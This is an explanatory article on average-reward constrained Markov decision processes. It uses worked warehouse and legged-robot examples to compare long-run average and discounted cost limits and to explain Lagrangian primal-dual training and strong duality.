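# Average-reward constrained Markov decision processes: long-run safety limits in robot control, language model fine-tuning and diffusion models

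## What a long-run average constraint is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a task in which an agent acts step by step to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of harm or resource use, called the cost, under a limit. In the average-reward version, the task never ends, and reward and cost are the average amounts per step that a way of behaving produces over the long run. The model comes from operations research, and much of the current work on it is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error.

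### The parts of the model

A robot carries boxes around a warehouse all day. Its *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next. This simple example has only two states, a cool motor and an overheated motor. An *action* is what the robot does in one step. It can drive fast or slowly when the motor is cool, but has to stand still when the motor is overheated. The *reward* is a number for useful work, here 1 for a step of fast driving, 0.5 for a step of slow driving and 0 for standing still. The *cost* is a second number, which the designer keeps separate from the reward. It is 1 for every step with an overheated motor and 0 for every other step.

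A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose that a cool motor overheats with probability 0.1 per step during fast driving and never during slow driving, and that an overheated motor recovers with probability 0.4 per step. These probabilities do not depend on how many times the motor has already overheated. Real motors wear out, so a modeller who cares about wear has to include it in the state.

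A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always drive fast" is a policy, and so is "when the motor is cool, drive fast one time in three". A trained neural network that turns camera images into motor commands is also a policy, but it covers far more states.

For a policy π, the average reward and the average cost are

J_r(π) = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · E[sum of the first T rewards]

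J_c(π) = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · E[sum of the first T costs]

where E is the expectation over everything random in the run. The average-reward CMDP is then the problem

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

with b the *limit*, the most average cost that the designer will accept. A task with several costs has one such line for each.

Papers write the same constraint in different ways. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) require the average cost to be at most zero, which is the form above after subtracting b from every cost. In *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic*, Satheesh, Barman and colleagues (2026) require J_c ≥ 0. They still call c a cost, but it measures slack, so for the robot it would be b minus the overheating cost.

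### Where the process spends its time

Let the robot always drive fast, and let p be the share of steps on which its motor is overheated. Over a long run the motor has to enter the overheated state as often as it leaves it. It enters at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − p) and leaves at a rate of 0.4 × p, and setting the two equal gives

p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2

The robot is overheated on 20% of steps, so with a cost of 1 per overheated step, its average cost is 0.2. It drives fast on the other 80%, so its average reward is 0.8. These shares, 80% cool and 20% overheated, are the policy's *stationary distribution*. In general, the average cost is the sum of the costs of all state-action pairs, each weighted by the share of steps the policy spends there.

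The starting state does not affect the long-run average here. A robot that starts cool is overheated with probability 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three. If it starts overheated, these probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Both sequences move halfway to 0.2 at each step, so the early difference becomes negligible when the sum is divided by a large T.

Under "always drive fast", both states are *recurrent*, meaning that the process keeps coming back to them. If the robot always drives slowly and starts overheated, it recovers after 2.5 steps on average and never overheats again. The overheated state is then *transient*, meaning that the process eventually leaves it for good, and the average cost is exactly 0 despite the cost at the start. If the robot instead always drives fast and a broken fan makes recovery impossible, the cool state is transient. The motor overheats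 after ten steps on average, and every step from then on has a cost of 1, so the average cost is 1.

By definition, the long-run average gives no weight to cost in transient states but counts a permanent fault in full, however late it occurs. This matters to anyone using the average as a safety measure, because a collision that happens once in the robot's life and leaves no lasting damage does not change it.

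Theorists usually restrict which of these cases can occur. Satheesh and colleagues assume that the MDP is *ergodic*, meaning that under every policy each state can be reached from every other state and the process does not cycle with a fixed period. No state is then transient under any policy, so the assumption excludes permanent breakdown. It also excludes the warehouse robot, because slow driving never leads back to the overheated state. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, also treat the weaker *unichain* case, in which each policy has a single set of recurrent states and possibly some transient ones. The robot fits this case as long as its fan works. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) assumes only that the MDP is *weakly communicating*, which is weaker still. A policy may then have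 several separate recurrent sets, as when a robot stays in whichever of two rooms it starts in, and the policy's average cost can depend on the starting state.

### What the limit does to the best policy

Set the limit at 0.1. "Always drive fast" has an average cost of 0.2 and breaks it. "Always drive slowly" has an average cost of 0 and earns only 0.5 per step. The best policy lies between them, and a small calculation finds it. Write *fast*, *slow* and *hot* for the long-run shares of steps that the robot spends driving fast, driving slowly and standing overheated. They have to satisfy

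- fast + slow + hot = 1
- 0.1 × fast = 0.4 × hot (the motor overheats as often as it recovers)
- hot ≤ 0.1 (the limit)

The average reward is fast + 0.5 × slow. Substituting the two equations gives 0.5 + 0.375 × fast, so the robot should drive fast as often as the limit allows. The solution is fast = 0.4, slow = 0.5 and hot = 0.1, with an average reward of 0.65. The motor is cool on 90% of steps and the robot drives fast on 40% of all steps, so when the motor is cool, the robot should drive fast with probability 0.4/0.9 = 4/9.

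This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and fast standard methods can solve it. Aggarwal and colleagues write out the general version, which has one unknown for each pair of state and action. It requires the transition probabilities (0.1 and 0.4 in the example), which nobody knows in advance in most practical problems.

The best policy is also randomised. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that this is not always true with a constraint, as do Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. In the example, only a mixture of fast and slow uses up the whole allowance.

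The limit controls how often the motor overheats but doesn't affect how long it stays hot each time. Spells of overheating still last 2.5 steps on average, and about one in a hundred lasts ten steps or more, the same as under "always drive fast". If long spells ruin motors, then a limit of 0.1 on the average is the wrong one, and the designer should give the later steps of a spell more weight in the average or limit each run separately.

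### Three ways of adding up cost

The long-run average is one of three common ways to turn a stream of costs into one number. An *episodic* task ends and the environment returns to a starting state, as when a video game restarts after a win or a loss, so the natural quantity is the total cost of an episode. The *discounted* total covers an endless run but multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later costs count for less. Aggarwal and colleagues trace discounting to finance, where money loses value over time. The long-run average gives every step the same weight.

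The three measures come out as follows for the robot that always drives fast.

| Way of adding up | Formula | Starts cool | Starts overheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode of 10 steps | E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c₉] | 1.60 | 3.60 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | E[c₀ + 0.9 c₁ + 0.81 c₂ + …] | 1.64 | 3.45 |
| Long-run average | lim (1/T) E[c₀ + … + c_{T−1}] | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first two measures are totals, which become comparable with the average after dividing the episode total by 10 and multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ = 0.1. A robot that starts cool then scores 0.16 on both, and one that starts overheated scores 0.36 on the episode measure and 0.35 on the discounted one. Unlike the long-run average, both measures depend on the starting state. The figure of 0.16 is correct if someone resets the robot to a cool motor every ten steps. If nobody resets it, 0.16 is too low, and a limit of 0.18 would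 accept a policy whose true rate is 0.2. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, make the general point that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding bound on average cost.

So the choice depends on whether the task ends. Zhang and Ross give Go as an example of an episodic task, because each game finishes, and robot locomotion and queues as examples of continuing tasks. In a continuing task the total reward is typically infinite, so rewards have to be averaged or discounted in some way.

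### Where the framework came from

Lodewijk Kallenberg and Keith Ross worked out much of the theory of constrained MDPs in the 1980s. Kallenberg used linear programming, and Ross studied randomised policies. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought the theory together, and current papers still cite it as the standard source. Many of the problems came from communication networks. Yu, Bae and Lee use an early example from Djonin and Krishnamurthy (2007), in which a wireless transmitter should use the least average power while keeping the average delay under a bound.

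Aggarwal and colleagues describe a similar problem with the roles reversed. A sensor sends packets to a server and earns a reward of 1 for each packet that arrives. Sending uses power, and average power has to stay within a limit. The state is the quality of the radio channel and the number of packets waiting, and a sensible policy holds packets back until the channel is good or the queue is long. A long-run average suits this problem because the sensor runs for months, no single transmission matters much, and a battery or power budget does constrain the average.

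### What recent papers give as their motivation

Recent theory papers claim a wider range of uses. Satheesh and colleagues prove that a learning method with neural-network estimates converges on average-reward CMDPs. In the introduction to their March 2026 preprint, they name three safety-critical fields and cite one study for each, covering transportation (Al-Abbasi and colleagues, 2019), healthcare (Tamboli and colleagues, 2024) and robotics (Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023). The introduction does not discuss or cite work on language models or diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or other sample through many small denoising steps. Naskar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, give nearly the same list and add communication networks.

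The paper by Yu, Baek and Lee lists language models with autonomous driving, robotics and healthcare as areas where a system must avoid unsafe behaviour. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a language model against a reward learned from human comparisons, often formalise safety as a CMDP. But a CMDP need not include a long-run average, and such an average is meant for processes that continue indefinitely, while a chatbot's reply ends.

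There is less support for diffusion models. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on average-reward CMDPs, lists generative modelling among the fields to which reinforcement learning has contributed, alongside robotic control, autonomous systems and resource allocation, but this refers to reinforcement learning in general. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) treats text-to-image diffusion as a constrained MDP, with a safety estimate that tracks whether the denoising process is heading towards a copy of a training image. However, its constraint is on reaching a bad set of states, not on a rate over an endless run.

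The case for using the average is mostly assertion in these introductions. Naskar and Aggarwal write that it captures steady-state performance and so suits continuing tasks, and Aggarwal and colleagues go further and say that it fits most practical scenarios. Lu and colleagues start with a wireless controller that must keep average connectivity above a target, which is a clear long-run average constraint, but then analyse the discounted problem.

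It helps to ask three separate questions about robots, language models and diffusion models. Does the setting need an explicit cost and limit, or would a well-chosen reward have the same effect? If it needs a limit, should that limit apply to the long-run average, or to each episode, reply or run? And do the guarantees that theorists prove, under assumptions such as ergodicity, hold for the systems people train and use?

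## Why a discounted safety limit can miss long-run harm

Most reinforcement learning methods use discounted totals (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*), so a designer who wants to limit long-run cost will often limit discounted cost instead. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) warn in *ACPO* that training then favours policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. The severity of this problem depends on the discount factor γ and on how slowly the situation changes during a run.

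Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ again puts it on the same scale as the average. The result is the *normalised discounted cost* of a policy π:

D_γ(π) = (1 − γ) · E[c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + …]

Multiplying the discounted sum of costs by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of the cost per step, because the weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses the same factor.

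### Two policies under the same limit

Take γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.1. Suppose that under one policy, dust slowly clogs the warehouse robot's fan. The motor stays cool for 300 steps and is then overheated for good, at a cost of 1 per step. The normalised discounted cost of this *late-harm* policy is

(1 − γ)(γ³⁰⁰ + γ³⁰¹ + …) = γ³⁰⁰ = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

This is less than half the limit, although the long-run average cost is 1, the highest possible.

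Under another policy, the robot starts with an overheated motor, needs 50 steps to cool down and never overheats again. This *early-harm* policy scores

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ⁴⁹) = 1 − γ⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

This is almost four times the limit, although the long-run average cost is 0. A designer who relied on the discounted limit would accept the robot that ends up permanently overheated and reject the one that recovers.

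A discount factor closer to 1 brings both scores nearer to the average.

| Policy | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late harm (cost 1 from step 300 on) | 0.049 | 0.741 | 0.970 | 1 |
| Early harm (cost 1 for the first 50 steps) | 0.395 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0 |

With γ = 0.999, both policies' discounted scores are on the same side of the limit as their averages, but only because the fan clogs so early. With any discount factor below 1, permanent harm meets the limit if it begins late enough. Permanent harm that begins after n steps scores γⁿ, so it meets the limit of 0.1 if it begins after at least 230 steps with γ = 0.99, 2,302 steps with γ = 0.999 or 23,025 steps with γ = 0.9999.

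### When the two measures agree

Suppose that the first state of a run comes from the policy's stationary distribution. The next state then has the same distribution, and so does every later one. The expected cost is therefore J_c at every step, and

D_γ = (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) · J_c = J_c

This holds for any γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give this explanation for rewards in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, and it works the same way for costs. We can check it with the robot that always drives fast. With γ = 0.9, its discounted cost was 1.64 from a cool start and 3.45 from an overheated one. Its motor is cool on 80% of steps and overheated on 20%. Weighting the two costs by these shares gives 2.0, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives 0.2, which equals the robot's average cost.

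The two measures therefore differ because the run starts away from the stationary distribution and takes a long time to reach it. The late-harm policy is an extreme case, because the motor is always overheated in its stationary distribution and the run takes 300 steps to get there.

The choice of γ matters even when a run lasts long enough to settle down. The stationary distribution depends on the policy, so it changes whenever training changes the policy. Common algorithms also choose actions by comparing discounted futures from the current state. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose both routes return to the choice after five steps and the reward of 2 arrives on the fifth. Going right then earns 0.4 per step and going left earns 0.2. But the algorithm compares 1 with 2γ⁴, so it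 goes left whenever γ is below about 0.84.

Naik and colleagues also object to judging a policy by its discounted value from the start state. They argue that in a task that never ends, this gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life, and the agent may never return to the start state. This is a good objection when the designer cares about the long-run rate, but a weaker one for a safety limit if people are standing next to the robot when it is switched on.

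### How close to 1 the discount factor has to be

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, use a bound on the gap between the two measures. It depends on the *bias* h(s) of each state s, which is the total cost above or below the long-run average that a run builds up because it starts in s. The *bias span* H is the difference between the highest and the lowest bias. The bound is

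|D_γ − J_c| ≤ (1 − γ) · H

To see why, write the expected cost in state s as J_c + h(s) − E[h(next state)], which follows from the definition of the bias. Putting this into the discounted sum and collecting terms gives

D_γ − J_c = (1 − γ) · (h(start) − a weighted average of h over later states)

and the bracket cannot be larger than H in either direction. Wei and colleagues write their constraint as "at least b" rather than "at most b", but this makes no difference to a bound that holds in both directions.

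For the robot that always drives fast, H is 2, so the gap is at most 0.02 with γ = 0.99. For the late-harm policy, H is 300, because a run that starts with a clean fan avoids 300 steps of cost. The bound is then 0.3 with γ = 0.999 and 0.03 with γ = 0.9999, close to the true gaps of 0.26 and 0.0296. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 3, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1 when costs lie between 0 and 1.

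A designer who knows H can make a discounted limit safe by tightening it. If D_γ is at most b − (1 − γ)H, then the average cost is at most b. With b = 0.1 and H = 300, the tightened limit is 0.07 for γ = 0.9999. For γ = 0.999 it is −0.2, which no policy can meet.

The learning algorithm that Wei and colleagues propose for average-reward CMDPs works by solving discounted problems. It requires H and B, an upper limit on the expected number of steps before the process enters its recurrent states. If the designer tolerates a violation of ε, the algorithm sets 1 − γ = ε/(16(B + H)). With ε = 0.05 and both B and H equal to 300, γ is about 0.999995, much closer to 1 than the values people normally use in training.

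Discounting is less of a problem when there is no safety limit. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines a *Blackwell discount factor* for each MDP. For any discount factor γ between this value and 1, every policy that is best for the discounted total reward is also best for the long-run average.

Adding a limit can break this exact match, as in the warehouse robot example. With an average limit of 0.1, the best policy is to drive fast with probability 4/9 when the motor is cool. Suppose instead that the robot starts cool and the limit is D_γ ≤ 0.1. The cool start lowers the discounted cost a little, so the robot can drive fast more often and still meet the limit. The best policy now drives fast with probability (1 − 0.6γ)/(0.9γ). Its long-run average cost is 0.124 for γ = 0.9, 0.102 for γ = 0.99 and 0.1002 for γ = 0.999. The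 excess over 0.1 shrinks as γ approaches 1 but remains for every γ below 1. A Blackwell discount factor only has to rank policies correctly, and a small error in every score need not change the ranking. A limit compares the score with a fixed number, and the best policy often meets that number exactly, so even a small error can allow a policy that exceeds the average limit.

In practice, nobody knows H in advance. Zurek and Chen (2025) remove the need to know it for average-reward problems without a cost limit in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*. They use confidence intervals on performance to choose the discount factor from the data.

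### What a discount factor near 1 costs in learning

Setting γ very close to 1 gives later harm more weight, but it also makes learning harder. The number 1/(1 − γ), often called the *effective horizon*, is roughly how many steps ahead the discounted total extends. It is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. To include at least 99% of the total weight, an estimate must cover 459 steps of a run when γ = 0.99 and 46,050 when γ = 0.9999.

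Longer runs also make estimates noisier because they include more random events. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a lower γ reduces the variance of the estimated gradient (the direction in which to change the policy) but makes the estimate systematically wrong for the average reward. They show a similar trade-off on a small grid-navigation task with Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action in each state. High discount factors slowed learning, low ones led to worse policies, and the turning point was about 0.83. Across similar tasks, this turning point changed with the number of states and with a constant in the reward, so a value that works on one task may fail on another.

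Other problems also arise as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross prove that a standard bound on how much a policy update can hurt performance becomes uninformative, and Naik and colleagues report that most algorithms for discounted values become increasingly unstable.

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, reach a more favourable conclusion about discounting. They study learning from a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, again without a cost limit. The number of samples that guarantees a near-best policy grows as 1/(1 − γ)³, so going from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by a thousand. That factor assumes a fixed error in the discounted total, which itself grows tenfold. For a fixed error per step, the factor is only ten. They also prove that, with a suitably chosen γ, a discounted method needs no more samples for the average-reward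 problem than the best possible method, up to a constant factor. So discounting can be a good way to compute a long-run policy if γ is chosen for that purpose.

### Where discounting is the better choice

A discounted total is the right measure if the designer has reason to care more about early cost, or if the task may stop at any moment. Suppose that after every step the robot has a 1% chance of being taken out of service for good. It is still working at step t with probability 0.99ᵗ, so its expected total cost before it stops equals the discounted sum with γ = 0.99.

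For the late-harm policy, this total is 4.9, spread over an expected service life of 100 steps. The score of 0.049 is then correct, because 95% of robots are out of service before the fan clogs. A conversation that may end after any turn fits the same model. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that the chance of stopping must be the same in every state and for every action. This condition fails if someone switches a robot off because it overheats.

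Discounting also makes the mathematics easier. Many algorithms learn future costs by repeated updating. A discounted update replaces the estimate for state s with

c(s) + γ · E[estimate for the next state]

If two sets of estimates differ by at most d before the update, they differ by at most γd afterwards, because the costs cancel and averaging over next states cannot widen the gap. This property is called *contraction*, and it means that repeated updates remove any initial error. The update for the long-run average is

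c(s) − J_c + E[estimate for the next state]

which has no γ to shrink the error. If every estimate starts 1 too high, every estimate is still 1 too high after any number of updates.

An error that is the same in every state is harmless by itself, since only the differences between states affect which action is better. But J_c is also an estimate, and if it is slightly wrong, the error enters at every update and the estimates drift. Satheesh and colleagues name the lack of a contraction as a main difficulty of the constrained problem, where errors in the estimated costs, the policy and the penalty on cost can feed into one another until learning diverges. Some average-reward methods do have convergence guarantees, and Naik and colleagues point to several.

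Contraction helps less as γ approaches 1, though, because each update removes a smaller share of the error. Reducing an error tenfold takes 230 updates with γ = 0.99 and 23,025 with γ = 0.9999. Permanent harm meets a limit of 0.1 if it is delayed by the same number of steps, because both numbers come from solving γⁿ = 0.1. Raising γ to give late harm more weight therefore also slows the removal of errors.

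### Harm that the long-run average leaves out

The early-harm policy would still have an average cost of 0 if the motor stayed hot for the first million steps. In the setting of Wei and colleagues, where the cost per step is at most 1, the expected cost before the process enters its recurrent states can be as high as B. A limit on the average cost does not reduce this early cost.

Dewanto and Gallagher describe a partial remedy, a family of stricter criteria that first compare policies by long-run average and then break ties by bias, which counts the early steps. These criteria would rank a robot that never overheats above one that overheats for 50 steps. But they only rank policies, so a designer who needs a maximum has to add a separate limit, for example on the total cost of the first 1,000 steps.

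Tasks that end are a more basic problem. The usual way to fit them into an endless model is to add a final state that the process never leaves and in which nothing more happens. Every policy then has a long-run average cost of 0, however much harm it did before the end, so a limit on the average has no effect. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest modelling the repetition instead, with a reset that starts the next episode, so that the average becomes the cost per step over many episodes. This works, but a policy can then get under a safety limit by making episodes longer, without doing less harm in each one. For example, a policy that causes one unit of harm in each episode of ten steps has an average cost of about 0.1, and it can halve this by adding ten harmless steps to each episode.

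The average is also the wrong measure when a single event is unacceptable, such as a collision that injures someone. Treating the collision as permanent, with a cost of 1 at every step from then on, doesn't fix this. The average cost is then the probability that a collision ever happens, and in an endless run even a constant risk of one in a million per step makes this probability 1. A careful policy and a reckless one therefore have the same average cost. A limit on the probability of a collision within the robot's service life would distinguish them.

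When harm adds up gradually, whether the long-run average is a reasonable approximation depends on the robot's service life. The early-harm robot has a cost of 0.25 per step if it works for 200 steps, and it meets the limit of 0.1 only if it works for at least 500. The late-harm robot is within the limit if it stops working before step 333 and breaks it if it works much longer. If both robots work for 100,000 steps, their costs per step are 0.0005 and 0.997, so the long-run averages of 0 and 1 are close enough.

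## How an adjustable penalty enforces a limit

Standard reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so it cannot directly keep a second number under a limit. A common workaround is to give cost a fixed weight w and train the policy on the reward minus a penalty, r − w·c. An adjustable penalty uses the same formula but changes the weight during training, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the average cost is below.

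### Why a fixed penalty is not a limit

A legged robot walks all day and chooses between two gaits at every step. The fast gait has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.4 in joint wear. The slow gait has a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.05. The limit on the average cost is 0.1.

With a penalty weight of w, a fast step is worth 1 − 0.4w and a slow step 0.6 − 0.05w. These are equal at w = 8/7, or about 1.143. For any smaller weight, the best policy always walks fast, and its average cost of 0.4 is four times the limit. For any larger weight, the best policy always walks slowly, which gives an average reward of only 0.6 at half the cost limit. The best policy within the limit takes a fast step one time in seven. Its average cost is (0.4 + 6 × 0.05)/7 = 0.1, and its average reward is (1 + 6 × 0.6)/7, or about 0.657.

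No fixed penalty weight makes this policy the only optimal one. At a weight of exactly 8/7, every mixture of the two gaits is optimal, including this one and always using the fast gait.

The right weight also depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer doubles all rewards, the threshold doubles to about 2.286. At a weight of 1.5, the robot used to choose the slow gait, but now it chooses the fast one, which breaks the limit. Doubling the rewards doesn't change the limit of 0.1 or the best allowed policy, which is to walk fast one time in seven.

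*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an average-reward example with the same difficulty. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region (so at most two-thirds outside it) and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return. Choosing each move with probability 1/2 meets both requirements exactly and is optimal. The requirements could instead be replaced with a fixed bonus for each step in a region, where the two regions' bonuses may differ and a step at the base earns 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity. If the larger bonus is above 1, the best policy stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, all policies are equally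 good.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compare fixed and adjustable penalties on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. With an adjustable penalty, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid did. The adjustable penalty gave 84% accuracy at the target, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search might find a fixed weight that works, so the experiment mainly shows that a fixed weight is harder to tune.

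A fixed penalty is the better choice if the designer knows how much harm matters relative to reward. If each unit of joint wear leads to repairs worth 1.5 units of reward, the always-slow policy is best and a limit adds nothing. Ramirez and colleagues also recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The adjustable version starts from a function called the *Lagrangian*,

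L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

where λ is the *multiplier*. For a fixed λ, the term λb is a constant, so the best policy is the same as with a fixed penalty weight of λ. A *primal-dual method* also changes λ, by alternating between two updates:

- **Policy:** improve π on the reward r − λ·c.
- **Multiplier:** replace λ with max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − b)), where η is a step size.

If the average cost is 0.4, the limit is 0.1 and η is 0.5, then λ rises by 0.15. The policy update can be a full round of reinforcement learning or a single small step. In *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs*, Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) take one gradient step on the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, before each change to the multiplier. In practice J_c is estimated from data, so both updates are noisy.

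At the solution, the multiplier equals the extra average reward per unit increase in the limit. Raising the two-gait robot's limit from 0.10 to 0.11 lets it walk fast on 17.1% of steps instead of 14.3%. This adds about 0.0114 to the average reward, which is the multiplier, 8/7, times the 0.01 increase in the limit. If the limit is above 0.4, the robot can always walk fast, and the multiplier is 0.

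### Why the right multiplier gives the right reward

For each multiplier λ, let d(λ) be the highest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. d(λ) is never below the best reward a policy can earn within the limit, because any policy that meets the limit has J_c ≤ b, so the penalty term either adds to its reward or leaves it unchanged.

For the two gaits, d(λ) is the larger of 1 − 0.3λ (always fast) and 0.6 + 0.05λ (always slow). It falls from 1 at λ = 0 to its lowest value, 0.657, at λ = 8/7, then rises to 0.7 at λ = 2. The lowest value equals the best allowed reward. This equality is called *strong duality*, and when it fails, the difference is the *duality gap*. The multiplier update moves λ in the direction that lowers d, so with small enough steps λ approaches the value where d is lowest.

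Average reward and cost in a CMDP are not linear in the policy's action probabilities, so strong duality is not obvious. The warehouse robot from the earlier example has an average cost of 0.2 if it always drives fast and 0 if it always drives slowly. If it drives fast half the time when its motor is cool, its average cost is 0.111 rather than the 0.1 that linearity would give.

Reward and cost are linear in the shares of time that the robot spends in each state-action pair, however, which is why its best policy came from a linear program. If x(s, a) is the share of steps spent in state s taking action a, the general version is:

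maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to

- Σ x(s, a) = 1, with no share below 0
- Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ x(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′ (the process enters each state as often as it leaves it)
- Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ b

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sums without a subscript run over all state-action pairs. Dividing each x(s, a) by the total share of state s turns the shares back into a policy.

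The average of two achievable sets of shares is also achievable, so the set of achievable shares is convex. For the warehouse robot, averaging the shares of "always drive fast" and "always drive slowly" gives the shares of the best policy found earlier, which drives fast with probability 4/9 when the motor is cool.

When there are finitely many states and actions, and each policy has a single recurrent set, linear programming theory gives strong duality if some policy meets the limit. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) use the same convexity to prove strong duality for discounted totals with continuous states and actions, if rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limits with a margin. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues apply the result to long-run averages.

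The linear program also shows why the best policy may have to randomise. A linear objective has a maximum at a corner of the set of allowed shares. Without a limit, each corner comes from a policy that picks one action in each state. The limit cuts through this set and creates new corners on the edges between the old ones. The policy at a new corner mixes the two policies at the ends of its edge. A single limit requires randomising in at most one state.

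### When the policy is a neural network

The argument depends on every mixture of shares being available. Suppose the two-gait robot's controller must choose one gait and keep it. The best allowed reward is then 0.6, from always walking slowly. The function d(λ) is the same as before, so its lowest value is still 0.657. This leaves a duality gap of 0.057, which no multiplier can close.

Neural networks can have a milder form of the same problem. Many controllers output one target speed plus random noise, which cannot produce a mixture of one-seventh fast and six-sevenths slow. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is small if the network can approximate every policy closely. But they add that the networks in the literature do not meet this condition in general, because they mostly output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Their bound on the resulting error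 in the shares of time is ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the approximation error. This bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee for the long-run average.

Bai and colleagues study the average-reward problem directly and note that strong duality fails for general parameterised policies. A policy with a good Lagrangian value may therefore still have a poor reward or a large constraint violation, so they bound reward and violation separately. Their proof assumes ergodicity and the Slater condition.

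### How the Slater condition bounds the multiplier

The *Slater condition* is the assumption that some policy π₀ meets the limit with room to spare, so that J_c(π₀) ≤ b − δ for some δ > 0. At the best multiplier λ*, strong duality gives

best allowed reward = d(λ*) ≥ J_r(π₀) + λ* · δ

and therefore

λ* ≤ (best allowed reward − J_r(π₀)) / δ

For the two-gait robot, always walking slowly meets the limit with δ = 0.05 to spare. The bound is (0.657 − 0.6)/0.05, or about 1.143, which equals the correct multiplier λ*. A designer doesn't know the best allowed reward in advance, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ* is at most 1/δ, which is 20 here.

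Algorithms use such bounds to keep the multiplier from growing without limit. Bai and colleagues keep it between 0 and 2/δ. This requires a value for δ, and an overestimate can make the cap too low to enforce the limit. For example, if the two-gait robot's multiplier were capped at 1, always using the fast gait would remain the best policy.

If the limit is exactly 0.05, only the always-slow policy meets it and the Slater condition fails. Strong duality still holds, but every multiplier of 8/7 or more is optimal. If the limit is below 0.05, no policy meets it and the multiplier grows forever. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this growth is a useful warning that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

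### Why the latest policy can break the limit

Strong duality gives the right reward but does not guarantee that training ends with the right policy. Suppose the two-gait robot starts from λ = 0 with η = 1 and finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round.

| Round | Multiplier | Best gait | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | fast | 0.40 |
| 5–6 | 1.20, 1.15 | slow | 0.05 |
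| 7 | 1.10 | fast | 0.40 |
| 8–13 | 1.40, falling by 0.05 per round to 1.15 | slow | 0.05 |
| 14 | 1.10 | fast | 0.40 |

From round 7 on, the pattern repeats every seven rounds, with one fast round and six slow ones. Over a cycle, the average cost is exactly 0.1 and the average reward is 0.657. But the latest policy always either exceeds the cost limit or is slower than the limit requires. A smaller η makes the multiplier move less, but the gait still switches between fast and slow.

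The average meets the limit because the multiplier accumulates the excess. Each round adds η · (J_c − b) to the multiplier, so after N rounds starting from λ = 0, the average excess is at most λ/(ηN). The multiplier never rises above 1.4 here, so the average excess is at most 0.01 after 140 rounds.

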